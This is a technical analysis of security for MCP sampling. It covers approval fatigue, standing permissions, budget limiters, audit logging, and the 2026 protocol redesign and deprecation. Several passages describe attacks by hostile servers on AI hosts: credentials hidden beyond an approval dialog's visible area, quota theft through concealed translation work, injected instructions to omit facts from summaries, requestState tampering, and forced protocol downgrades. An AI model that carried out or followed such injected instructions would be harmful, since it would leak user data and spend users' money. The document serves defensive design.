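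*Sampling and roots*, part of the Model Context Protocol's Python SDK guide, explains that the client answers sampling requests through a callback and doesn't mention an approval step. The independent library mcp-use is similar: registering its onSampling callback also declares the capability, and the callback has to return the model's result. With either library, a developer could write a callback in a few lines that forwards the server's messages to a model provider and returns the answer. The user would get an approval dialog only if the developer built one.

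The library may be used in applications without a screen, which is a good reason to leave the approval dialog to the developer. Model Context Protocol's *Understanding MCP clients* likewise gives the client complete control over user permissions and security measures. But the simplest working callback is also the least safe. A library could instead require two functions, one to approve the request and one to run it. The developer of an overnight program could still approve everything automatically, but would have to do so explicitly in the code.

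A developer can easily grant access to one server at a time by registering the callback for the summariser's client and leaving it out for the others. In the Python SDK, a tool that requests a completion from a client without this capability fails with error −32021. Model Context Protocol also advises server developers not to request extra context, partly because almost no client declares the necessary capability.

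| | VS Code | Visual Studio | Client built on the Python SDK |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default | Ask the user | Ask the user | Off until the developer registers a callback |
| What consent covers | An additional dialog on first use, so probably more than one request | Apparently one sampling call | The developer decides |
| What the user can read | The announcement doesn't specify | All details of the request; Microsoft doesn't mention the completion | The developer decides |
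| Models | The user selects which ones a server may use | Microsoft mentions no limit | The developer decides |
| Host context and tools | The announcement doesn't specify | Microsoft doesn't specify | The developer decides |

### Why approval breaks down in a tool loop

The July 2026 text of the Model Context Protocol still recommends that users be able to review both the prompt and the completion. One example in the Python guide generates a one-sentence description of a book. Reviewing both takes a few seconds in that case, because the prompt is a single line and the answer can't exceed 60 tokens.

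A tool loop takes far longer to review. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the first prompt has 1,000 words and each of the next nine adds 300 words of tool calls and results. Each prompt repeats the one before it, so the ten prompts contain 23,500 words in total. At 240 words a minute, a user would need about 98 minutes to read them, plus time to review the completions separately.

The host could show only the new text, which would reduce the total to 3,700 words, or about 15 minutes of reading. That is still a long time to supervise a task the user wanted to hand over. The host would also have to check that the server hadn't changed the earlier messages, since the user would no longer see them.

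Some server software will probably make such loops more common. AI SDK's *MCP Sampling AI Provider* describes an add-on for the AI SDK, a toolkit for building applications on language models. The add-on lets a server's code use sampling like an ordinary model service, paid for by an existing subscription such as Copilot in VS Code. A developer could move an existing agent onto it without redesigning the agent, and each of the agent's model calls would become a sampling request. An agent designed to run unattended may make dozens of calls for one task.

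Users can also miss information that an approval dialog includes. Huang and colleagues, who tested how seven clients handled malicious tool descriptions, found that the dialogs in Claude Desktop and Cline contained all the parameters of a tool call, but users had to scroll sideways to read the longer values. Their attack put stolen credentials in a parameter called "sidenote", beyond the visible part of the dialog, so a user who clicked "Approve" without scrolling would have released them. Hiding content this way would be even easier in a sampling request, because a prompt is usually much longer than a tool parameter and may contain a whole document.

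Huang and colleagues also assumed that users tend to approve tool calls without careful inspection, especially when the calls are frequent. They call this approval fatigue but didn't measure it. The assumption is plausible and may explain why so many developers want automatic approval. But the argument against reviewing every request applies to careful users too, who would have to spend 15 minutes reading in the example above.

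Approval is more useful for rare decisions. If a weather server that has never used sampling requests a completion, the user can refuse without reading the prompt, because a weather forecast shouldn't need a completion. An approval dialog also makes sense when a request goes beyond what the user has already allowed. If dialogs appear only in such cases, users have more reason to read them.

### The case for standing permissions

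With a standing permission, the user decides once what a server may do, and the host enforces that decision on every request. This replaces a question few people can answer well ("Is this 3,000-word prompt safe?") with an easier one ("Should this file summariser be able to use my model?"). The host can check the server, the model and the attached data with ordinary code, so the checks stay consistent over many requests, when a user might tire of reviewing them.

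A server can change after the user approves it, as postmark-mcp did. Reviewing every request would give the user another chance to notice the change, but a user who has approved the same server a hundred times will probably approve it again. Making approvals expire is more reliable, although a server can still do harm between renewals.

Another objection is that standing permissions tend to become too broad. If a dialog offers "Always allow" next to "Allow once", users who want to get on with their work have a reason to choose "Always allow". This can be worse than repeated approval, because one hurried click removes all later checks. The objection applies mainly to unlimited permissions. The host can set the limits itself, so that even the broadest option grants access to one model for a fixed time.

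A workable policy for the file summariser would have five rules.

- The host denies sampling by default. It doesn't declare the capability to a newly installed server, even if the user has approved that server's tools.
- The user or a company administrator grants sampling to one server at a time. The dialog names the server and explains that it can run its own prompts on the user's model and will receive the answers. The summariser may use this permission only during a call to summarize_file.
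- The host runs each request as an isolated model call, with no outside context and none of its own tools.
- The grant names the models that the server may use. For summaries, this could be one inexpensive model from a provider that the company has already approved for its documents. The host ignores the server's request for anything stronger.
- The grant expires after 30 days. It also ends if the server's package, version or address changes, although the host can't detect a change to the code behind a remote server's address.

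If a request falls outside the grant, the host refuses it or asks the user to approve it. For example, the summariser might offer the model a tool for the first time or request a completion when no summary is in progress. If the host asks the user, the dialog can show which rule the request would break, so the user doesn't have to search the whole prompt for a problem.

Under this policy, a user with five sampling servers would answer about 60 renewal questions a year. Reviewing every prompt and completion would require 60 decisions in three loops of ten calls each. To reduce the number of renewal questions, the host could let unused permissions lapse without asking, and could also renew permissions for 90 days where the company has checked the new version itself.

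The policy has the same gaps as an isolated model call, so it still needs a usage limit and checks on tool results.

The rules also require more from hosts than the documentation describes. VS Code's model menu covers one of the five rules. Neither of Microsoft's announcements mentions an expiry date or a link between permission and a particular tool. Developers who build their own clients can implement all five rules in the sampling callback and the code around it, but they may decide the work isn't worthwhile now that sampling is deprecated.

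### What surveys of public servers can show

Large surveys of MCP security usually examine servers, because researchers can reach public servers directly. In *Exposed by Design*, Padilla (2026) confirmed 640 public servers in July 2026 and tested 414 of them with automated attacks. He found 68 reportable vulnerabilities, and 91.8% of the tested servers had no OAuth login.

These results don't show whether clients handle sampling safely. Padilla studied an attacker who sends requests to a server, whereas a sampling attack goes from the server to the client. A missing login may let strangers call the server's tools, but it doesn't affect whether a user's editor asks before running the server's prompt. Such scans also miss servers that run on a user's own computer, as a file summariser often would.

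The survey is still relevant to permissions because it shows how easily an attacker might take over a legitimate server. On the confirmed servers, Padilla counted 687 tools that could run system commands without access controls. An attacker who ran commands on a summarising server could probably rewrite its prompts and use every sampling permission its users had granted. Of the 464 servers confirmed in the third round of measurements, 41.6% had disappeared three days later. Some may only have been offline temporarily, but turnover on this scale is a good reason for permissions to expire.

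A scan could also estimate how many servers depend on sampling. According to modelcontextprotocol.info, the July 2026 rules require a server to return error −32021 when it needs a capability the client hasn't declared. A researcher could call tools without declaring sampling and count these errors, but would need the server owners' permission because calling an unfamiliar tool might delete data or send a message.

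Researchers would have to test the clients themselves to measure their safeguards. They could start with the test server used on Claude Code and have it also send a harmless prompt to each client that declares sampling. A tester would have to watch the screen to see what the user can read and change. But if the server's record showed that a completion arrived within two seconds of a long prompt, it would almost certainly mean that nobody had reviewed the prompt.

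## Usage limits and audit logs

A server with a narrow standing permission can still run up a large bill, because the permission controls which model the server uses but not how much. To prevent this, the host can set a budget that covers all of a server's requests and reserve each request's cost before running it. The host also needs its own log, since a patient attacker can stay within any budget. Official and industry guidance covers logging fairly well but offers little on budgets.

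### Guidance on resource limits

The Coalition for Secure AI is an industry project with contributors from companies including Anthropic, Google and IBM. Its *Model Context Protocol (MCP) Security* (2026) sorts nearly forty threats into twelve categories, including the absence of resource limits. The paper warns of "denial of wallet", in which an attacker triggers so many model or tool calls that the victim faces unexpected costs. MCP sets no limit on total usage, but a sampling request does have a maxTokens field, so the paper slightly overstates the problem when it says that MCP has no specifications for token limits, call quotas or cost management.

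The coalition says less about remedies. For this threat it points readers to its network and transport controls, but only one of them, a cap on message size, limits resource use. A server could stay under such a cap and still send ten thousand messages. The coalition mentions sampling once, as a way to send malicious instructions directly to a model, and doesn't connect it with cost.

The US National Security Agency's May 2026 guidance, *Model Context Protocol (MCP)*, doesn't mention sampling. It comes close when it warns that MCP servers may query clients instead of only answering them, which reverses a familiar pattern. It also describes prompt storms and recursive tasks, but as threats to servers, whereas sampling puts the host's account at risk. It mentions rate limiting only in a list of ways to filter output and gives no numerical limit.

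OWASP, a non-profit foundation known for its lists of common software flaws, has a beta version of a top ten for MCP, but none of the ten categories covers usage limits or sampling. The foundation's guide for server developers does recommend quotas and rate limits per session, according to the *OWASP MCP Security Guide*, a summary by the security company Bastion. FlowHunt's *MCP Security Checklist*, another company's paraphrase of OWASP's advice, lists limits on memory, processor time, API calls and file use. Such limits mainly protect a server from its clients. A host that accepts sampling requests needs protection from servers, so it has to track prompts, model tokens and spending.

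### Why maxTokens is not a budget

The maxTokens field caps only the output of one request. The server also chooses the length of the prompt and how many requests to send. Suppose it sets maxTokens to 10, sends a 100,000-token contract and asks whether it contains a certain clause. At illustrative prices of $2 per million input tokens and $10 per million output tokens, the input would cost 20 cents and the output a hundredth of a cent. An attacker could use such requests to sort thousands of documents.

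In a tool loop, the input grows even if every completion is short, because each request repeats the history. Suppose, again with illustrative numbers, that the first prompt has 4,000 tokens and each round adds 1,500 tokens of tool calls and results. The tenth prompt then has 17,500 tokens. For n rounds, the total input is:

n × 4,000 + 1,500 × n(n − 1)/2

For ten rounds, this gives 10 × 4,000 + 1,500 × 45 = 107,500 input tokens. Setting maxTokens to 1,000 limits only the output, to 10,000 tokens over the ten rounds, which is less than a tenth of the tokens the model processes.

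| Rounds | Total input tokens | Most output tokens | Highest cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 4,000 | 1,000 | $0.018 |
| 5 | 35,000 | 5,000 | $0.12 |
| 10 | 107,500 | 10,000 | $0.315 |
| 20 | 365,000 | 20,000 | $0.93 |

Doubling the number of rounds from ten to twenty almost triples the cost.

Tool descriptions also add to the input, because the model needs them in every round. *MCP in production* (Kearns, 2026) cites GitHub's measurements of its own automated workflows, where a server with 40 tools added 10 to 15 kilobytes to each round. At roughly four characters per token, that is 2,500 to 3,750 tokens per round, or 25,000 to 37,500 over ten rounds. GitHub measured ordinary tool use, but a server that offered the same tools in a sampling loop would add a similar number of tokens.

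Many model providers charge less when a prompt begins with text they have recently processed, so a real loop may cost less than the table suggests. The host shouldn't rely on this discount when it sets a budget, because a server can prevent it by changing an early message in each round.

### Building a limiter

A limiter can start with a rate limit for each server. A common method is the token bucket, whose "tokens" are permits, unrelated to a model's tokens. Suppose each server's bucket holds up to ten permits and the host adds one every 30 seconds. Each request uses one permit, and the host refuses requests when the bucket is empty. A legitimate server can then send ten requests quickly for one tool loop, but over a longer period it can average only two a minute.

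A server that starts with a full bucket could send 130 requests in an hour. If each had 100,000 input tokens, the 13 million tokens would cost $26 for input alone, so the host also needs a cumulative budget, such as 50 cents for each user task and $2 a day for each server. Money is a better unit than tokens because output usually costs more than input and prices differ between models. If the user has a subscription with a quota, the host can count usage against that instead.

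The host has to decide what counts as one task. If every tool call received a new budget, a server could get another budget by returning a result that leads the main model to call the tool again. It is safer for all tool calls that follow from one user message to share a budget.

A cap on rounds, such as twelve requests per task, is also useful. The protocol has no field that identifies a loop, so the host counts every request the server sends during the task. The cap catches unintentional errors as well. Kearns describes a GitHub workflow in which an agent called a repository search tool 342 times in one run, although the job involved only local files. Those were ordinary tool calls, but a faulty sampling loop could waste model calls in the same way.

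Requests that run at the same time cause a further problem, because the host learns the exact cost only when the model has finished. Suppose a task has used 45 of its 50 cents and five requests arrive together, each costing 4 cents. Each one fits the remaining budget, but all five would bring the total to 65 cents. The host can prevent this by allowing only two requests at a time and reserving money before each model call:

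1. Count the input tokens, or estimate them on the high side.
2. Calculate the highest possible cost, which is the input tokens times the input price plus maxTokens times the output price.
3. Add this cost to the money already spent and the money reserved for other requests. If the total is within both the task budget and the daily limit, reserve the amount. Otherwise, refuse the request. No other request may change the balance during this step.
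4. Run the model.
5. Replace the reservation with the actual cost, using the provider's token counts. If the call fails without returning any counts, keep the reservation until the provider's records show the cost.

If the user has to approve the prompt, the host should reserve the budget after approval. Otherwise an unanswered dialog would tie it up.

### A normal and an abusive server

Suppose an honest server runs the ten-round loop described above, with completions that average 600 tokens. The bucket has enough permits for all ten requests. The host reserves 1.8 cents for the first request and 4.5 cents for the tenth. After settlement, the loop has cost 27.5 cents, which is within the 50-cent budget, and the user doesn't notice the limits.

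Now suppose a user asks an abusive server for a summary, and the server instead sends 200 requests to translate documents for its operator's customers. Each has 10,000 input tokens and a maxTokens value of 10,000, so each could cost 12 cents and all 200 could cost $24. The bucket is full, so the host accepts ten requests and refuses 190. It runs two and makes the other eight wait. If every translation uses its full allowance, the first four cost 48 cents. A fifth would exceed the budget, so the host refuses the remaining six. The attacker gets four translations, and the host can warn the user that the server tried to send 200 prompts for one summary.

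An attacker who works slowly can take much more. If the server adds one translation to each summary, every task stays within the 50-cent limit. A user who requests 20 summaries a day would reach the $2 daily limit, so the server could take almost $60 a month from that user, and almost $60,000 a month from a thousand such users.

These limits are meant to accommodate a ten-round loop, so they are too loose for a file summariser. A summary with 4,000 input tokens and up to 1,000 output tokens costs at most 1.8 cents. With a budget of 5 cents per task, the host would refuse every 12-cent translation, but the server could still split its work into smaller pieces and spend the remaining 3.2 cents. At 20 summaries a day, the extra spending would be 64 cents a day, or about $19 a month.

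A tight budget will sometimes block legitimate requests. For example, summarising a 40,000-token report would cost up to 9 cents, almost twice the limit. The host could then show the user the price and ask whether to continue.

An attacker who publishes five servers would get five daily limits, so the host also needs a cap for the whole account. Each server's limit should be well below that cap, or one server could use up the whole cap and block the others.

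Companies may prefer to enforce limits at a gateway, a program that all traffic passes through. Kearns points out that, since the July 2026 revision, gateways can limit request rates by reading only the message headers. Those headers give the method and the tool's name but not the number of model tokens. Because sampling now takes place through repeated tool calls, a gateway that reads only headers would probably count one more tool call and miss the sampling request. The budget therefore belongs in the host, or in a gateway between the host and the model provider. A spending limit on the provider account is a useful backstop, but the provider usually can't tell which MCP server caused a charge.

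### What an audit record should contain

The guidance is more useful on logging. NSA recommends logging every tool and model invocation with its exact parameters, the identities involved and, where feasible, cryptographic hashes of the results. A hash is a short fingerprint calculated from a text. Although NSA doesn't mention sampling, its advice covers it because every completion requires a model invocation. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends that hosts, clients and servers all be able to record which tools ran, with which parameters and in response to which prompt.

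OWASP's page on missing audit records, *MCP08:2025*, lists seven essential fields: the time, agent, session, tool, parameters, a summary of the response and, where applicable, the user. For the file summariser, these would show who ran summarize_file on which report, but not that the server sent six prompts, which model answered or how many tokens it used. OWASP's checklist also includes logging prompt contents, which would fill part of this gap. The July 2026 revision removed protocol sessions, as Kearns explains, so the host has to assign its own identifier for the session field.

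A record for sampling needs more fields.

| Field | What the host stores | Question it helps answer |
|---|---|---|
| Request | Time and the host's own request number | In what order did things happen? |
| Server | Name, version, address and connection | Did the server's behaviour change after an update? |
| Origin | The user's message and the open tool call | Did the prompt fit what the user wanted? |
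| Content | Prompt and completion, or their hashes, with any edits by the user | What did the server request and receive? |
| Model use | Model, input and output tokens, cost | Which server caused this charge? |
| Approval | Who or what approved each step, and how long it took | Did anybody have time to read the prompt? |
| Policy | The rules in force, the remaining budget and any reason for refusal | Did the limits work? |
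| Consequences | The tool result and any later tool calls | Did the completion lead to an action? |

The host should log refused requests too, because the 190 refusals in the example above are the clearest sign of abuse.

The last field is the hardest to fill in reliably. The host can connect a tool result to the tool call during which the server requested a completion. But if the assistant writes a file two turns later, the host can't determine for certain whether the tool result or the user's message led to that write. It can still record the order of events so that an investigator can work backwards from the file.

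### What OpenTelemetry captures

Developers can store some of these fields in a standard format. OpenTelemetry is an open standard for recording what software does, including traces, which follow one operation through several programs. The attributes in OpenTelemetry's *MCP* include the method name, protocol version and resource address. Its list of methods includes sampling/createMessage, so a trace can show that a server requested a completion. pkg.go.dev's *mcp* (2026) documents a Docker package that implements these conventions and has a constant for the same method.

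OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative client AI spans* recommends recording input and output token counts for model calls but makes recording the full text of messages opt-in. OpenTelemetry still marks these conventions as in development, so field names may change.

Together, the two sets of conventions cover the method, the model and its token use. They appear to have no standard field for the user's approval or the policy applied, so a host would have to define its own fields. Under the July 2026 revision, a trace that relies on method names may also miss sampling, for the same reason that a gateway that reads only headers may miss it.

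The host and server have to use the same trace identifier to connect their steps. A Model Context Protocol design record documents how to carry it in a message's _meta field. Faults are much easier to find when the server passes the identifier on, but a hostile server can drop or change it, so the host should also link records through its own connection and request numbers.

Tracing tools use the word "sampling" differently, to mean keeping only a fraction of traces to save storage. This is fine for measuring speed, but an audit log has to keep every record, or the one that explains an unexpected charge may be missing.

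### Full text or hashes

A log of the full prompt and completion gives an investigator the best evidence. It also creates another copy of everything the server sent, such as an unpublished quarterly report, a customer's address or a password in a configuration file. OWASP lists secrets in protocol logs among the causes of its top risk for MCP. TrueFoundry, which sells AI infrastructure, treats capturing prompts and completions as a policy decision for each organisation. This is reasonable because the value of the evidence depends on what the prompts contain.

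Hashes avoid most of this exposure. If someone later presents a prompt, the host can hash it and check for a match in the log. But a hash can't reveal the wording of a prompt that nobody kept. In Unit 42's quota theft test, a log with only hashes and token counts would have shown that the completion was unusually long, but not that the extra text was a short story.

An ordinary hash also reveals short answers. If a completion can only be one of eight categories, anyone with access to the log can hash all eight and see which one matches. The host can prevent this by using a keyed hash, which nobody can calculate without a secret key, and storing the key separately from the log.

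Removing sensitive passages from logs is another option. OWASP advises redacting or masking such data, and it counts suppressing logs too broadly as a weakness. Software can find a credit card number fairly easily because it has a fixed format. It is much more likely to miss a planned merger described in ordinary sentences, so redacted logs still need encryption and restricted access.

A sensible compromise is to keep token counts, approvals and keyed hashes for a long time but delete the redacted text sooner, perhaps after 30 days. The host can keep the text longer if a request exceeded a limit or a user reported a problem. Legal duties may set a different period. OWASP cites PCI DSS, the payment card security standard, which requires at least one year.

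Most of the text in a tool loop is repeated, so the host can save storage by keeping each new part once and referring to it afterwards. The ten prompts in the earlier example contain 107,500 tokens, but only 17,500 are new. The host can also compare each prompt with the stored parts to check whether the server has rewritten the history.

### Why the host has to keep the record

The server is the party under suspicion, and it could leave its extra requests out of a log or invent an innocent explanation for them. Even an honest server doesn't know whether a person approved the prompt, what the user changed or how many tokens the request consumed.

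The server's log is still useful as a second source. If the host recorded six prompts for one summary and the server recorded one, an investigator has good reason to disconnect the server. Only the server's operator can record what the server did with a completion, although a malicious operator has no reason to record this honestly.

A log on the user's computer may not be safe either. The Coalition for Secure AI points out that a local server using MCP's standard input and output connection typically runs with the same privileges as the host. A malicious server could therefore delete its own entries from the log unless the host isolates it.

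Hashes can make such tampering visible. If each record includes the hash of the one before it, changing or deleting an early record breaks the chain. But an attacker who can edit the whole file could recalculate an ordinary chain, so the host has to send the latest hash or the records themselves to another machine. OWASP recommends append-only storage and requiring two people to authorise deleting logs. A company can arrange this through its central security system. A private user probably can't, but could at least compare the host's log with the model provider's usage page.

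### Finding abuse in the log

By the time someone reads the log, the model has used the tokens, a remote server may have received private data, and the assistant may have written a file. An automatic alert can shorten the delay before someone notices. OWASP lists unexplained spikes in API billing as a warning sign, and the NSA recommends feeding MCP logs into an organisation's existing monitoring system.

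An alert for spikes won't catch a slow attacker whose use is the same every day, but comparing completion lengths across versions of a server might. Suppose a company's 500 employees use the same summariser, and its completions average 200 tokens. If the average rises to 500 after an update while the files stay about the same length, the server may have started adding work of its own. A single user would hardly notice 300 extra tokens, but the change would be obvious across all 500 employees. An honest developer might also have decided to offer longer summaries, so somebody still has to read a few of the stored completions.

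If the server was malicious from its first day, there is no earlier version to compare it with. The company could instead compare the server's token use with that of another summariser, or run the server on test files before approving it and calculate how many tokens a summary should use.

Some attacks don't show up in these figures. An instruction to omit a loss from a summary, for example, barely changes the token count. Someone could find it only by reading the stored prompt, and would need a reason to do so before the host deletes the text.

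## The 2026 redesign and the move to direct model access

In the revision of 28 July 2026, MCP's maintainers changed how sampling requests are sent and began to retire sampling. Under the new message pattern, a server can request a completion only in response to a call from the client, which closes one gap in the older text. The pattern does not address the content of prompts, their total cost or who keeps a record of them. The maintainers suggest that servers call a model provider directly instead of using sampling. This usually protects the user's model account, but it hides the prompts from the host.

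### Why the maintainers changed the pattern

The main reason for the redesign was the cost of running servers. *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (SEP-2322; Roth and McCaffrey, 2026) describes a tool that runs on several machines behind a load balancer, which spreads incoming requests among them. Under the old pattern, machine A sent its question to the client and kept the tool call open. The client's answer arrived as a separate request, which the load balancer might deliver to machine B, where nothing was waiting for it. To handle this, the operator needed either a database shared by all the machines or a load balancer that always sent a client's requests to the same machine. A shared database is expensive for something as simple as a weather tool, and fixed routing loses the call if the machine fails.

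The proposal's security section covers only clients that tamper with a server's data. The security argument for tying requests to client calls comes from the earlier proposal on associated requests, published by Model Context Protocol. If every request belongs to a call, the client knows why the server needs the information and can better decide whether to provide it.

### A file summary under the new pattern

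Under Model Context Protocol's *Multi Round-Trip Requests* (2026), the client starts every exchange and the server only answers. Summarizing the quarterly report now takes five steps.

1. The client sends tools/call for summarize_file, with the file's name. The message also lists the client's capabilities, including sampling.
2. The server reads the report and returns a result of the type "input_required". The result contains a sampling request under a name the server chose, such as "summary". It may also contain requestState, a string that the server wants back later. This result ends the first call.
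3. The host checks the prompt, asks the user if its policy requires approval, and runs the model.
4. The client sends tools/call again with the same arguments and a new request number. It adds the completion, under the name "summary", and an exact copy of requestState.
5. The server returns the finished summary with the type "complete", or another "input_required" result.

In a tool loop, steps 2 to 4 repeat for every model call.

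The pattern removes a practical reason for skipping user approval, because no connection has to stay open while the user reads the prompt. Servers can still set a deadline, and those that use the Python library's default settings reject returned state after ten minutes, according to Model Context Protocol's guide *Multi-round-trip requests*. If the user approves the prompt quickly but reviews the completion too late, the host pays for a completion that the server rejects.

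The new pattern also gives hosts finer control over scope, because the Model Context Protocol now requires clients to declare sampling on each request instead of once per connection. A host could declare sampling when calling summarize_file and omit it when calling the same server's other tools. It could apparently also omit it from the repeated call in step 4, which would limit each summary to one round of completions. A hostile server might still request more, but the host would have a simple rule for refusing.

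### The state that the client carries

The server doesn't have to keep the call's state between steps 2 and 4, because it can put whatever it needs to continue into requestState. A summariser, for example, might store a list of finished chapters there. Clients MUST NOT read or change the string, but a malicious client could do both.

*Designing requestState for Multi Round-Trip Requests* (Körbächer, 2026) gives an example of a client tampering with the state. A server that deletes files stores the current step, the names of three files and the operation. At step 1, it asks the user to confirm the deletion. The client returns a changed state with step 2 and the path of a system file. If the server accepts this state without checking it, it skips the confirmation and deletes the system file.

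The server can prevent this by attaching a message authentication code, such as the HMAC used in AttestMCP, to the state. If the client changes "step 1" to "step 2", the code no longer matches and the server rejects the call. Only the server needs the key, because it is checking its own message.

Somebody can still misuse an unchanged state by resending it later, from another account or with a different file. Model Context Protocol therefore recommends that the protected state include the user's identity, a short expiry time and a fingerprint of the original call. These fields don't prevent repeated use within the time limit, so a server that redeems vouchers, for example, has to keep its own record of which ones it has redeemed.

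The final text is stricter than the proposal about tampering but looser about identity. Roth and McCaffrey only recommended encryption where tampering was a concern, but under the final rules servers MUST protect the integrity of any state that affects authorization, access to resources or business logic. The proposal also required servers to bind user-specific state to the user, while the final rules only recommend including the user's identity.

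How the state is protected depends on the library. The Python library's standard server class encrypts the state and checks it on return, but its low-level server does neither unless the developer adds it. The TypeScript library's helper signs the state without encrypting it, so a client can read the contents, according to Model Context Protocol's *Supporting protocol revision 2026-07-28*. In *The New MCP Specification*, an article for the security company Akamai, Zavodchik, Fogel and Meiri warned before the release that a server with weak checks could let an attacker take over another user's unfinished task. They also criticised the specification for leaving the choice of protection to each developer.

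All these checks protect the server and its other users from a dishonest client, but they don't protect a user from a dishonest server, which can sign any state. The host's content filters can't examine the state, since clients MUST NOT interpret it. This is harmless if the state never reaches a model, but Körbächer notes that ordinary application code may copy it into conversation records. A host should therefore keep the state out of the model's context, where a hostile server could use it to deliver instructions.

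### Gaps that remain

A server can now send a sampling request only when the client calls a tool, reads a resource or fetches a ready-made prompt. The revision also removes the session identifiers that an attacker could use to place a message in another user's queue. Zavodchik and colleagues say both changes reduce the ways to attack MCP.

Banning unprompted requests probably has little practical benefit, because almost no published code sent them. A hostile summariser can wait until the user requests a summary. All three of Unit 42's attacks began with a tool call that the user wanted, so they would fit the new pattern. The server still writes the prompt as free text, and the rules don't require the prompt to match the tool's purpose.

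The total cost also still has no limit. Servers MAY return "input_required" repeatedly for the same call, and Körbächer points out that nothing in the protocol stops one from doing so forever. He advises counting the rounds in requestState, but a hostile server won't keep an accurate count. The Python client stops after ten rounds by default, which is a better safeguard because the server doesn't control it.

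Even this limit doesn't cap the number of model calls, because one result can contain several sampling requests and the specification sets no maximum. The abusive server could request its 200 translations in ten rounds of twenty. A host therefore has to count every request in each result against the budget.

A programming mistake can make even a non-malicious server waste money. Servers that use the Python library's automatic form of sampling check that the prompt is the same each time the client repeats the call. If a developer puts the current time in the prompt, the prompt never matches, so the server discards the completion and requests another until the client reaches its limit. At 1.8 cents per summary, as in the earlier example, ten useless completions would cost 18 cents.

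Logging depends on the host as much as before. By default, the Python client handles the rounds and returns only the final result, so the code that called the tool doesn't receive the prompts in between. Developers can record each prompt in the sampling callback, but to inspect whole rounds and refuse certain kinds of request, they have to run the loop themselves, which takes only a few lines of code.

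The Model Context Protocol's July 2026 sampling page does little to fill these gaps. Its security list has the same seven items as the November 2025 page, and user approval, content validation and rate limiting are still recommendations. The rule on maxTokens appears stricter. Clients MUST now respect the number, whereas the November schema required servers to supply it and allowed clients to generate fewer tokens. This makes completion length more predictable, but the server still chooses the number.

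### Why the maintainers are retiring sampling

The deprecation proposal, SEP-2577, grew out of a meeting of MCP's core contributors. According to Van Gent, they chose sampling, roots and logging as the three features with the lowest adoption relative to their complexity. He argues that each has a workable alternative outside the protocol and that keeping such features burdens everyone who builds a client or server. He adds that direct access to a provider gives servers full control over the choice of model and its settings. This is a mixed benefit for users, because sampling was designed to leave that control with the client.

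Van Gent also calls the effect on security "net positive". He describes sampling as the most security-sensitive of the three features because servers could use it for prompt injection and data extraction. His argument is sound for the protocol, since a server can't make a client without sampling run a prompt this way. He also claims that deprecation introduces no new security concerns, but he doesn't examine what happens to keys, prompts and user data when servers follow his advice.

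The proposal records no objections, but it does explain why the maintainers didn't turn sampling into an extension, an optional addition to the core protocol. Van Gent writes that software must behave as if an extension doesn't exist unless the other side offers it, and that adding this logic to existing libraries across several protocol versions would be complex and error-prone.

That reason is less convincing because the maintainers moved tasks out of the core and into an extension in the same release, according to the Model Context Protocol changelog. The two cases aren't identical, since tasks were experimental and the maintainers redesigned them, but the move shows that technical difficulty alone doesn't rule out an extension. An optional version of sampling could have included binding rules on approval and budgets without burdening clients that didn't want it.

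### When sampling could disappear

Removal can happen no earlier than the first revision released on or after 28 July 2027, according to Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated Features*. The core maintainers decide on the removal and may delay it further. The fixed notice period improves on earlier practice. Model Context Protocol cites message batching, which one revision added and the next removed three months later without first deprecating it.

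Existing software can keep using sampling after a new revision of the protocol removes it. The client and server use a version that both support, and that version determines which messages are valid. If both support the November 2025 revision, they can continue to use its form of sampling.

The two message forms also explain why two pages of the Python library's documentation seem to contradict each other. One page from Model Context Protocol says that sampling works on every protocol version the library supports, while Model Context Protocol's *Deprecated features* warns that the older function, create_message(), fails on a July 2026 connection. Sampling works on every supported version through the newer function, Sample, which checks the version and either sends a standalone request or puts the same content in an "input_required" result. The older function fails on the new protocol because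 it sends a standalone request, which the protocol has no channel for.

Both forms reach the same callback on the client, so a host that puts its approval dialog, budget and log there covers old and new connections with the same code.

The gap that the redesign closed remains on connections that use the 2025 protocol, and these will probably be common for some time. Clients built with version 2 of the TypeScript library still use that protocol unless the developer opts in to the new one. Server developers also have a reason to wait. Körbächer explains that code that used to pause for an answer must be reorganised so it can restart from the top on each repeated call. Few developers will want to do that work for a feature that may disappear a year later.

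A hostile server may also be able to choose the old protocol. The TypeScript library has an automatic mode that tries the July 2026 protocol and falls back to the 2025 version if the server doesn't appear to support the new one. A server could trigger the fallback by responding as if it didn't support the new version, then send unprompted requests. The developer can prevent this by fixing the version at July 2026, but the client then loses access to older servers. Alternatively, the client can apply the rule from the proposal on associated requests to every connection, and return error −32602 to any sampling request that arrives when no call is open.

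### Who pays and who can see the prompts

In the official replacement, the server contacts a model provider directly. *SEP-2577 Deprecations*, the migration guide for the independent library mcpkit, likewise advises developers to "bring your own LLM client". The effect on the user depends on whose API key the server uses.

| | Sampling | Direct access with the developer's key | Direct access with the user's key |
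|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The holder of the host's account | The developer, who may charge users | The user |
| Who holds the key | The host | The developer | The user and the server |
| Who receives the prompt and any user data in it | The host and its model provider | A provider the developer chose | The provider that issued the key |
| Who can review prompts | The user, if the host shows them | The developer | The server's operator; the user only if the server shows them |
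| Who can keep a full log | The host | The developer | The server's operator |
| Who can limit spending | The host, per request and per server | The developer | The provider, for the key as a whole |

If the developer uses their own key, a server can no longer steal model quota, because the developer pays for whatever it requests, such as a short story or 200 translations. The host is no longer involved in the model call, so the server also can't obtain a completion that draws on other servers' data.

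The developer then has to pay for model use, a cost they avoided with sampling. A free summariser might have 1,000 users who each request 20 summaries a day. At the earlier price of up to 1.8 cents per summary, the developer would pay up to $360 a day, or $10,800 in a 30-day month. This gives developers of free tools a strong reason to ask users for a key.

A server that runs on the user's computer makes this even more likely. The developer can't safely include an API key in a program that anyone can download, because users could copy the key. The program has to use the user's own key or send the text through a service the developer runs. In the second case, a quarterly report that previously went only to the host's provider would also pass through the developer's machines.

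A malicious server with the user's key is more dangerous than one with permission to use sampling. It can send requests at any time, including when the host is closed, and its operator can copy the key to another computer. The host can't limit or record any of this, since the requests don't pass through it. The user must then rely on a spending limit at the provider, if it offers one, and on canceling the key.

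### Risks that move out of the user's sight

Two of Unit 42's three attacks, the pirate rule and the file write, would still work under direct access, because neither needed sampling. Hosts therefore still need the same checks on tool results.

Direct access makes a misleading summary harder to detect. With sampling, the prompt passed through the host, so a user or an investigator could find an instruction to leave out a large loss. With direct access, the host receives the finished summary but not the prompt. It could still compare the summary with the report.

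The host also loses control over how well the model resists injected instructions, which varied widely in the Gray Swan comparison. A developer who pays for every summary has a reason to choose a cheap model, which may be more vulnerable to a hidden instruction in the report. The user may not know which model the server uses.

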